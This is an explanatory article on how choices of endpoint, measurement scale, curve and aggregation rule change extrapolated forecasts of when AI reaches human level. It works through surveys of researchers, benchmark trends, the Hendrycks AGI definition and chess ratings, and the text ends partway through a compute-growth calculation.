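# Extrapolating AI progress: how the choice of metric changes the estimated distance to human-level AI

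## What an estimate of the remaining gap consists of

Extrapolating AI progress is a way of forecasting when AI will match people at some kind of work. A forecaster measures the remaining gap, which is the difference between the best current AI and a stated human level on a stated scale, then divides it by AI's recent rate of improvement. The human level may be narrow, such as experts' average score on a chemistry exam. Often it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields.

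The division is simple, but published answers have ranged from a couple of years to several centuries. People who agree on every test result can still reach very different estimates, because they must first choose what to measure and in what unit.

### Who uses these estimates

In a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma and colleagues say that government officials, investors and the leaders of AI laboratories need to anticipate where AI is heading. Some of them now have a formal duty to do so. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that makers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must state their assumptions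 and uncertainties. Estimating when a model will exceed a risk tier poses much the same problem as estimating when one will reach human level.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee that analyzes the "forecasted trajectory" of AI models that could enable AGI. The Deputy Secretary must report its findings to Congress by January 31, 2027. The investment firm Sequoia Capital, in *2026: This is AGI*, extended a measured growth rate into the 2030s to predict what AI agents would be able to do by specific dates.

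### Judged fractions and measured trends

Such a forecast can be based on people's judgments or on a series of measurements. The economist Robin Hanson collected judgments for *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post that he updated for five years. He asked people with two decades of experience in an AI subfield how far it had come in that time, compared with how far it still had to go to reach human-level abilities. Hanson, who had also worked in AI research, guessed 5–10% of the way.

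If a field covered a fraction f of the distance in t years, the rest takes t × (1 − f) / f years at the same pace. With t = 20, a judgment of 5% gives 380 years and 10% gives 180. Few people could say with confidence whether their field had come 5% or 10% of the way, yet that difference cuts the forecast by more than half. Hanson tried to remove one source of bias by asking about each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, since anyone looking back can pick out areas where progress was great.

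More recent fractions are much higher, and no easier to check. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put progress at 70–80% of the way to AGI in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He was using his personal definition, and he conceded that where to draw the line was more "a vibe" than science. The figure also lacks a starting date, so nobody can derive a rate from it, though Brockman separately expected AGI within a couple of years. By September he was saying that, for him personally, AGI had arrived, but he named no definition, test or threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out. An outsider cannot tell whether the last 20–30% took half a year or his sense of the line moved.

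A measured trend uses recorded results in place of judgment. These are usually scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to one AI model after another and score by the same rule. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the length of tasks instead of a score. Its data come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and give the length of task, in human working time, that each model completes with 80% probability. The paper fits a straight line to the logarithm of that length by release date and extends the line to the end of 2030. Readers can repeat the fit, and they can also object that it uses only the 10 models with "gpt" in their names, out of 32 in the dataset.

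If the logarithm of a quantity rises in a straight line over time, the quantity doubles at a fixed interval, called its doubling time. Suppose AI can handle tasks one-eighth as long as the target, and that this length doubles every seven months. Three doublings remain, which take 21 months. Extrapolating the length in hours at a constant rate would give 98 months from the same data, because the length grew by one-sixteenth of the target in the last seven months and fourteen sixteenths remain.

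Benchmarks become saturated when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Task length largely avoids this problem. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) places saturation above 90% and tracks it through the spread of scores among models of the same period, which shrinks toward zero. A forecaster who keeps using a saturated benchmark will see progress stop even if the models are improving as fast as before.

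### The formula

For a measured trend, the time left is

T = (g(H) − g(now)) / r

H is the endpoint, the performance that the forecaster counts as human level. The function g is the scale, which converts a raw result into the unit of progress. The rate r is the average past improvement per year on that scale, calculated as g(now) minus g at some earlier date, divided by the years in between. Dividing the remaining gap by r assumes that the past rate will hold, and is called naive linear extrapolation. "Linear" refers to the chosen scale, so a forecast that is linear in doublings is steeply curved in hours.

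Anyone who uses the formula has made five choices: the endpoint, the measure, the scale, the axis and the curve.

The endpoint can be a typical worker or the best specialist in the field, and Sarma and colleagues list AGI definitions of both kinds. The choice of measure can matter just as much. AGI Society collected the results of one OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which put it 2.4 points from a perfect score on one test and 58.6 on the other. The score on a single test can also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard connecting software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

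The axis is the quantity against which a forecaster measures the rate of progress. It is usually time in years, but it can also be computation. The computation used to train leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. A forecaster who uses a yearly rate therefore assumes that the conditions behind that rate, including this growth, will continue.

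### One pair of scores on four scales

To isolate the effect of the scale, suppose an AI system scores 20% on a benchmark, a newer one scores 50% a year later, and humans score 90%. The table applies the formula to these scores on four scales, where p is the score as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of the error rate has a minus sign so that it rises as scores improve.

| Scale | At 20% | At 50% | At 90% | Rate per year | Remaining gap | Years left |
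|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 50 | 90 | 30 | 40 | 40 / 30 = 1.33 |
| Logit, ln(p/(1 − p)) | −1.386 | 0 | 2.197 | 1.386 | 2.197 | 2.197 / 1.386 = 1.58 |
| Logarithm of the score, ln p | −1.609 | −0.693 | −0.105 | 0.916 | 0.588 | 0.588 / 0.916 = 0.64 |
| Logarithm of the error rate, −ln(1 − p) | 0.223 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 0.470 | 1.609 | 1.609 / 0.470 = 3.42 |

The longest answer is more than five times the shortest, though the arithmetic in both is correct, because the two calculations hold different things constant.

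Extrapolating in percentage points assumes that AI becomes able to do the same number of additional tasks every year, here 30 out of every 100. That would make sense if the tasks were spread evenly from easy to hard and ability grew steadily. The trend cannot continue beyond 1.67 years, when it reaches 100%.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success. At 20% the odds are 1 to 4, at 50% they are even, and at 90% they are 9 to 1. Extrapolating in a straight line on this scale means assuming that the odds multiply by the same factor every year, in this case four. The scale stretches both ends of the range, so going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 logits, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70.

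*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a simple model of how tests work that supports using the logit. A benchmark has a difficulty D, an AI model has a capability C, and the score follows an S-shaped curve in C − D: score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). The slope α reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. Taking the logit of both sides gives logit(score) = α(C − D), so if capability grows at a steady pace, the logit does too. The S-shape is an approximation that smooths over a cruder picture, in which the score rises in line with capability except where the benchmark is much too hard or much too easy.

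Extrapolating the logarithm of the score assumes that the score grows by a constant factor, here 2.5. Quantities without a ceiling, such as task length, can grow this way for a long time, but a percentage score cannot exceed 100%, and this forecast puts the system's score at 125% a year from now. That makes 0.64 years the least believable of the four answers.

Extrapolating the logarithm of the error rate assumes that the same share of the remaining errors disappears each year. The error rate fell from 80% to 50%, a cut of 37.5%. Further yearly cuts of that size would leave about 31%, 20%, 12% and 8%, so the system would fall below the human error rate of 10% during the fourth year. This assumption is reasonable for work on reliability, where developers fix the common faults early and take longer to find the rare ones.

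The logit is the sum of the other two logarithmic scales, so its estimate falls between theirs. At very low scores it behaves almost exactly like the logarithm of the score, and at very high scores like the logarithm of the error rate.

One more year of data might not be enough to choose between the three scales. Extrapolating on the error-rate scale gives a score of 69% a year from now, while extrapolating in percentage points or logits gives exactly 80%. A score of 80% would therefore count against the error-rate forecast but would not distinguish between the other two. Those two differ only near the top of the range, where the logit forecast bends below the straight line of the percentage-point forecast.

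The scale also changes how much the endpoint matters. Raising the human score from 90% to 95% lengthens the estimated wait from 1.33 to 1.50 years in percentage points, from 1.58 to 2.12 years in logits, and from 3.42 to 4.90 years on the error-rate scale. If the endpoint is 100%, the wait is infinite on the last two scales.

The remaining choice is which curve to fit. All four calculations draw a straight line on their own scale, and a straight line in logits becomes a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, when converted back to percentages. A forecaster can also fit a curve to the data directly. Krakauer did this for the best scores over time on five benchmarks, comparing a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S). The logistic curve fitted best for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and for the science questions of GPQA Diamond. A straight line fitted best for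 the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, and the Gompertz curve for the coding test HumanEval.

Some of these conclusions are weak. Each rests on seven to ten data points, and the three curves fit MMLU about equally well. The straight line and the S-curve differ clearly in fit only on GPQA Diamond and MATH, and a different one fits better on each. The choice of curve still has a large effect on the forecast, because a fitted S-curve has its own ceiling. Krakauer's ceiling for MMLU is 94%, so a forecaster who trusts that curve and sets the endpoint at 95% must conclude that AI will never reach it. The fitted ceiling for HumanEval is 104%, an impossible score, which suggests that the results had not yet leveled off enough to show where the ceiling is.

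### Reasoning from the difficulty of tasks

The formula works only once the score has started to change. If AI systems scored zero both last year and this year, the rate is zero and the estimated wait is infinite; in logits, even the starting point is undefined. The formula also can't be used when nobody has built a test. *AI is Racing Forward*, a late-2024 essay from Second Thoughts, argued that people judge AI on tasks that are easy to evaluate, such as passing the bar exam rather than practicing law, and leave out tasks that AI is not yet eligible to attempt. It compared AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, fast but with far to go, and concluded that AGI was not near.

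Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, started from the same blind spot but drew the opposite lesson. He noted that a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do omitted programming, mathematics and question answering, all of which had become central by 2025. A forecaster who extended the trends of 2016 would have missed them. Robotics and remote work similarly lacked good benchmarks when he wrote in March 2025. He thought that AI would score poorly on such benchmarks if they existed, and that extrapolating those scores in a straight line might put success decades or centuries away. He considered that unreasonable because benchmark scores have repeatedly failed to rise in a straight line.

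For such tasks Erdil reasoned from what the human brain needs. The brain shows that a system can do the work with about 10^15 operations per second, about 10^24 operations of training by the age of 30, a lifetime of data, and a learning algorithm compact enough for the genome to encode. He judged that developers already had the computation and data for most tasks but lacked the algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations, a limit derived from physics, while developers had so far used somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30.

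Erdil then assumed that the search was equally likely to succeed at each order of magnitude (factor of ten) between 10^30 and 10^45. He expected total spending to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the fifteen orders of magnitude and gives a chance of about 20%. He halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but thought the true figure was well above that because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

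This approach can be used for tasks on which there is no trend at all, but its estimate depends heavily on that even spread of probability, which Erdil adopted because he had no better way to narrow the range. He still considers extrapolation often more reliable for estimating the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level.

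## Deciding what counts as human level

In the earlier example, a system rose from 20% to 50% in a year, and human level was set at 90%. The table below uses the same two scores but different values for human level. Each entry is the number of years left, again calculated by dividing the remaining gap by the past rate.

| Scale | Endpoint 90% | Endpoint 99% | Endpoint 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 1.33 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
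| Logit | 1.58 | 3.31 | 4.98 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 3.42 | 8.32 | 13.22 |

Raising the human-level threshold from 90% to 99% accuracy adds less than four months to an extrapolation based on percentage points, but almost five years to one based on error rates. The permitted error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and if errors shrink by 37.5% a year, that tenfold cut takes 4.90 years.

An average graduate might get 90% on a test, and a specialist with time to check every answer might get 99%. Either score could reasonably count as human level.

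A forecaster who looks beyond a single test also has to decide how many kinds of work the AI must be able to do. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that AI had met some older definitions of AGI years before, but still lacked essential faculties by other definitions. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, a standard that leaves no remaining gap. The AI researcher Joscha Bach wants a system that learns and reasons much better than people after reading far less than they do. It is hard to tell from most benchmark scores how far away such a system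 is.

### Every task or every occupation

A survey of AI researchers shows how much the wording of an endpoint can matter. In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They described human-level AI in two ways and gave each description to a different number of respondents.

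The 1,714 respondents to the question about tasks estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The 774 respondents to the question about occupations estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

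Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. Half named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curves reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

The gap between the two dates is odd because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Other rounds of the survey found a gap too. In the 2022 round, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, and in the 2016 round they were more than sixty years apart.

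The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) examined in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so the curve fitting doesn't explain it either. Among people who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. Among people who gave probabilities, the median was a 50% chance within 40 years for tasks, but only 10% within 50 years for occupations.

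Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Respondents may have read "occupations" as including physical work and "tasks" as leaving it out.
- Despite the instructions, some may have thought about when employers would actually adopt the machines.
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable.

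The last explanation seems especially plausible. Both questions contain the word "every," but only one made people search for the hardest case before answering. That search may have moved the endpoint from most human work to the last work to be automated. Swapping the two questions' introductions would help test this.

Even with the endpoint fixed, forecasts depended on the form of the answer. The combined forecast for all tasks was 17 years among people who named years and 34 years among people who gave probabilities.

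Adamczewski treats the two wordings as descriptions of much the same event and combines them, using the median respondent instead of the average. He gets a 20% chance of that event by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement. A good reason for doubt is that when he plotted the probabilities people gave to full automation of occupations by 2080 and by 2100, he found one cluster near zero and another near certainty, so a date in the middle describes few people's views.

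The survey is also three years old, and some of its forecasts already look wrong. Respondents thought it would be 27 years before AI would be able to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. According to AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. An internal model generated the proof, and OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalize and verify it. The survey is better evidence of how wording affects forecasts than of when human-level AI will arrive.

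### The range of human performance

Both questions compare machines with "human workers" without specifying which ones. People vary widely in ability, and AI has sometimes taken decades to get from the bottom of the human range to the top.

The best-documented case is chess, where players have Elo ratings calculated from the results of their games. A beginner is rated about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200, while the highest human rating on record is 2882. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program reached about 800 in 1957, and the program Rybka passed the best humans in 2006 with a rating of 2902. Programs therefore took about 49 years to cross the human range, though the starting point is uncertain because it comes from a graph that gives no source.

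That is an average of 43 points a year. A forecaster who had known this rate in 1957 would have predicted that programs would match an average player in 1973, a professional in 1990 and the best player ever in 2006. Another possible endpoint was beating the world champion in a match, which IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997, nine years before any program had a higher rating than the best humans.

Chess programs did not improve more slowly after reaching human level, either. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, so programs had gained about 47 points a year since 2006, slightly more than before. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point," and the ratings support this, at least for chess.

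Other tasks took different amounts of time. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play, which it reached in 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives about 21 years from beginner to high professional level in that computer game. On ImageNet, a test of recognizing what is in a photograph, AI Impacts (2020) found that computers went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in only three years.

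These figures depend on both the width of the human range and how fast the technology was improving at the time, so we can't apply the 49 years from chess to accounting. The width of the range also depends on which people are included. The range from someone who has just learned the rules to a champion is much wider than the range among people who have all trained for years. For a forecast about jobs, the right comparison is usually the people who already do the job, and their abilities vary less than those of the general population.

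A forecaster can avoid some of this trouble by naming a point in the distribution, such as the median test taker. AGI Society reports that ARC Prize, the organization behind the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, used a median human baseline and found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than that baseline on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize warns against treating a near-perfect score on the benchmark as proof of AGI. Even with a clear human baseline for one test, a forecaster still has to decide how many other abilities the AI must have.

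### An average over ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to settle both questions. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It chooses which abilities count using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from decades of test results by studying which abilities vary together. Many modern intelligence tests are based on this theory.

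They took ten domains from this theory and weighted each at 10% to prioritize breadth. They then scored OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. The last column below is a naive linear extrapolation for each domain, in years from the release of GPT-5. It is based on the 2.40 years between the release of GPT-4 on March 14, 2023 and the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Both dates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

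| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Years to full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to understanding long documents | 6 | 10 | Reached |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 | Reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that learned routines do not solve | 0 | 7 | 1.0 |
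| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing them | 4 | 4 | Never |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, creating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 | 1.6 |
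| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 | Never |
| Total | | 27 | 57 | 3.4 |

The total rose by 30 points in 2.40 years, or 12.5 points a year. At that pace the remaining 43 points take 3.4 years, and AI reaches 100% in January 2029.

If the weakest domain decides, the extrapolation never reaches human level, because both models scored zero on memory storage. Retrieval and speed did not improve either. If researchers solved all three problems tomorrow, working memory would be the slowest domain. At its past pace, it would reach human level in October 2032, well over three years later than the average.

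The two calculations give different results even for the average. Ten of the 30 points came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks. If every other domain continues at its own pace until it reaches full marks, the total in January 2029 is 74%, and it never rises above 77%. Extending the total in a straight line gives 100% only by assuming that the stuck domains will start to improve as others reach full marks.

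That assumption may turn out to be right, since a score of zero is poor evidence that an ability will stay at zero. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, and the next major version scored seven out of ten.

The scoring is also coarse. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, examined the domains where the models lost points and found progress that the totals miss. Both OpenAI models got no credit for avoiding invented facts, but Anthropic's Claude models invented far fewer, so the retrieval score stayed the same partly because the two models compared came from the same company. Speed at a given level of performance was improving every year, even though the speed score did not change. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced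 the first reasoning models in 2024.

Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The crude straight-line extrapolation reaches 95% in August 2028, close to his 50% date. In a later note on the Khoja and Hiscott essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast. But in August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website, and two data points are too few to show whether the total is following a line.

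The definition refers to a well-educated adult, but Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which takes more than a college degree. Many real graduates would presumably fall short, so a forecaster who wanted to match a typical graduate would need a lower endpoint.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of relying on their total score, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores with it. They write that a system with a 90% score but no long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. The total doesn't reflect this limit, because a point gained in mathematics offsets a point lost in memory.

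In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) proposed replacing the average for this reason. He argues that human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning draws on working memory, for instance, and learning needs long-term memory. So he holds that a system that fails completely at one ability shouldn't count as general, however well it does on the others.

His alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ, and p other than zero,

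M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more influence to the weakest scores. The formula becomes the geometric mean as p approaches zero and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and as p falls toward minus infinity only the lowest score counts. A system that scores 90% in one domain and 10% in another has an ordinary average of 50%, a geometric mean of 30%, a harmonic mean of 18% and a minimum of 10%.

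Fourati rejects the pure minimum as impractical because it rises only when the weakest domain improves. He instead averages M(p) over p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (He gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, though the ten published scores add up to 57%.) A linear extrapolation of his measure reaches 100% in the spring of 2036, seven years later than the same extrapolation of the ordinary average.

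As support, he points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how close the numbers were.

A more serious problem is that the measure is very sensitive to scores near zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% instead would have given the same model 39%.

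The same sensitivity makes the measure hard to extrapolate. Fourati considers a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage instead of 0%. On the published scores, that change raises the ordinary average by only three points, to 60%, but raises his own measure from 24% to about 54%. A single breakthrough of this kind would invalidate a straight-line extrapolation to 2036.

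Rules that give extra weight to the weakest domain also depend on how the domains are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad human abilities from the psychological literature, in which long-term storage and retrieval are one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues score them separately. If the two are combined into one domain, scored at their average, GPT-5's lowest domain score rises from 0% to 20% and its geometric mean from 16% to 54%. The ordinary average rises only from 57% to 61%. Splitting the domains further lowers the scores. GPT-5 has 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but it scores zero on one of the five skills in that domain, and Fourati finds that the unweighted geometric mean of the five is only 5%.

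The ordinary average hides a missing ability, while the stricter rules can exaggerate one, so the choice between them depends largely on whether the forecast should count workarounds. Developers already make up for poor memory by giving a model very long inputs, and for unreliable recall by letting it search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality, since long inputs take a lot of computation and fail on work that builds up over weeks. That is a good reason to treat memory as a bottleneck if human level means having the same abilities as a person. But if it means getting the work done, a successful workaround closes the gap, and scoring memory at zero overstates the remaining distance.

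There are also rules in between. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and, as AGI Society reports, would treat success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Such a rule allows two failures, but exceptional performance on one task can't make up for a third. An eight-of-ten rule would still give an infinite wait when applied to the ten domains, because three of them show no progress.

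Changing which abilities are counted also moves the endpoint. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities such as motor skills because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor ability, on the grounds that the body is central to human thought. A system with perfect scores on every cognitive domain and no ability to move would score 100% under the first scheme and 50% under the second.

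*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the psychological approach with one advantage: its domains come from a theory that people making claims about AGI cannot rewrite to suit themselves. But adapting the approach to machines still leaves those people to choose the weights, the rule for combining scores and the conditions under which a model may use memory. The paper argues that they must disclose these choices, even though the underlying theory was not written with AI in mind.

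## Choosing the unit in which progress is counted

People who agree on the endpoint can still disagree about how much of the distance AI has covered, because that share depends on the unit of measurement. For example, Robin Hanson concluded from a survey he began in 2012 that human-level AI was centuries away. Two critics used the same answers but questioned whether equal shares of progress take equal time, and they concluded that it should arrive much sooner.

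### What researchers told Hanson

Hanson first put his question to a few people at a conference on uncertainty in AI who had worked in the field for twenty years. They roughly agreed with his own guess of 5–10%. Over the next five years he asked researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events, about fifteen in all. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists their answers, and the table below shows most of them. The last column shows how long the rest of the distance would take at the same pace, counted from the year of the answer.

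| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |
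| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | 180 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Typical answers were 5–10%. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson concluded that half of these subfields would take about two to four centuries to reach human level. He thought a broadly capable AI would probably take longer, because it would need human-level abilities in most subfields.

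Researchers sometimes disagreed even about the same subfield. Cardie and Kautz both judged progress in language, three years apart, and their answers imply 80 and 180 years. An answer of "less than 1%" may only mean "hardly any," but extrapolating from it gives two thousand years.

### A tenfold difference between two surveys

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compares Hanson's answers with those from a larger 2016 survey, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The survey's organizers contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded.

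Some of them answered a question much like Hanson's. They named the area of AI they had worked in longest and said how many years they had spent in it. They then considered three levels of progress: (A) where the area was when they started, (B) where it was now, and (C) where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks studied in that area. They estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C the area had covered so far.

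AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out those from people who said their area had already covered 100% or more. For each answer, it divided the respondent's years in the field by the fraction covered, subtracted those years, and added the remainder to 2020.

| Group | Answers | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 |
| Everyone in the 2016 survey | 107 | 36 |
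| Less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

The median was 32 years among people who gave machine learning or deep learning as a whole as their area, and 44 years among those who gave narrower areas, such as robotics. AI Impacts notes that one would expect the reverse if human-level performance in the whole field requires it in each part. The forecasts for tasks and occupations in the previous section were similarly inconsistent.

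Experience seems to explain part of the tenfold difference between 372 and 36 years, since Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. When AI Impacts applied the same filter to the 2016 survey, the median rose to 142 years, though only eight people were left. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have happened recently, so that people who started earlier also remember the slow years, or that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen.

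A third possibility is that people give similar fractions however long they have been in the field. An answer of 20% implies 24 more years if the person has worked in the field for six years, the median in the 2016 survey, but 80 more if they have worked in it for twenty.

The medians fit this pattern well. A person with six years in the field who answered 13% would produce the overall median of 36 years, and one with twenty years who answered 12% would produce the veterans' median of 142. If progress had been steady, the veteran should have answered about 33%, having seen more than three times as many years of it. This check is rough because it combines medians from different groups. But either the pace was far from constant, with almost no progress before about 2010, or the fractions are a poor measure of how far the field had come.

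That still leaves a gap between 142 and 372 years. Hanson's sample included subfields outside machine learning, such as knowledge representation, that the 2016 survey did not cover. He also asked people to judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, while the 2016 survey asked about "the tasks studied in this area," which may have shifted toward tasks that AI does well.

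Answers may also depend on when the question was asked. Nine entries in Hanson's survey mention whether progress was speeding up. No noticeable change was reported in the three from 2012, while acceleration was reported in four of the six from 2014 to 2016. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents also reported acceleration.

### Why Hanson trusted the fractions

Respondents to the 2016 survey also estimated directly when there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. Their median answer was 40 years from 2016, or 36 years from 2020, which matches the median from extrapolating the fractions. This match only weakly supports the extrapolation, since other wordings of the direct question produced quite different dates.

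Hanson had little faith in the direct answers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He argued that when people think about something abstract and distant, they rely on simple theories and overlook messy details. Someone who has spent twenty years on hard problems in one subfield knows the remaining obstacles, so Hanson considered that person's account of past progress a better basis for projection.

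He said this held only if the problems, tools, people and incentives all stayed roughly similar, and that "if the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant." His critics focused on the amount of computation available to researchers, which had been changing quickly all along.

### Counting in dollars or in logarithms

Mark Xu set out the criticism after interviewing Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI. Their argument starts with a $1 investment that grows by 10% a year and takes a little over 241 years to become $10 billion. After about 217 years, the investor has $1 billion, which is 10% of the target in dollars. Someone who assumed that the investment gained the same number of dollars every year would therefore predict a total of about 2,170 years, nine times the actual time.

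Measured in logarithms, the investor is 10% of the way to the target on reaching $10, because the money has grown by one of the ten factors of ten it needs. Reaching $10 takes 24 years, and multiplying by ten gives the right total, 240 years.

Judged progress in AI might behave like the dollars. Xu and Shulman tested the alternative, that it really does advance at a constant rate, by working out how much computation another 372 years of past trends would provide:

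1. If the world economy grows by 3.5% a year and the largest AI project keeps the same share of it, spending on that project grows more than 10^5-fold.
2. If the price of computation falls tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar buys about 10^48 times as much.
3. Together, these trends increase the computation available for training a single model by a factor of about 10^53.
4. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, took about 10^23 operations, so the largest model at the end of the period could use about 10^76.

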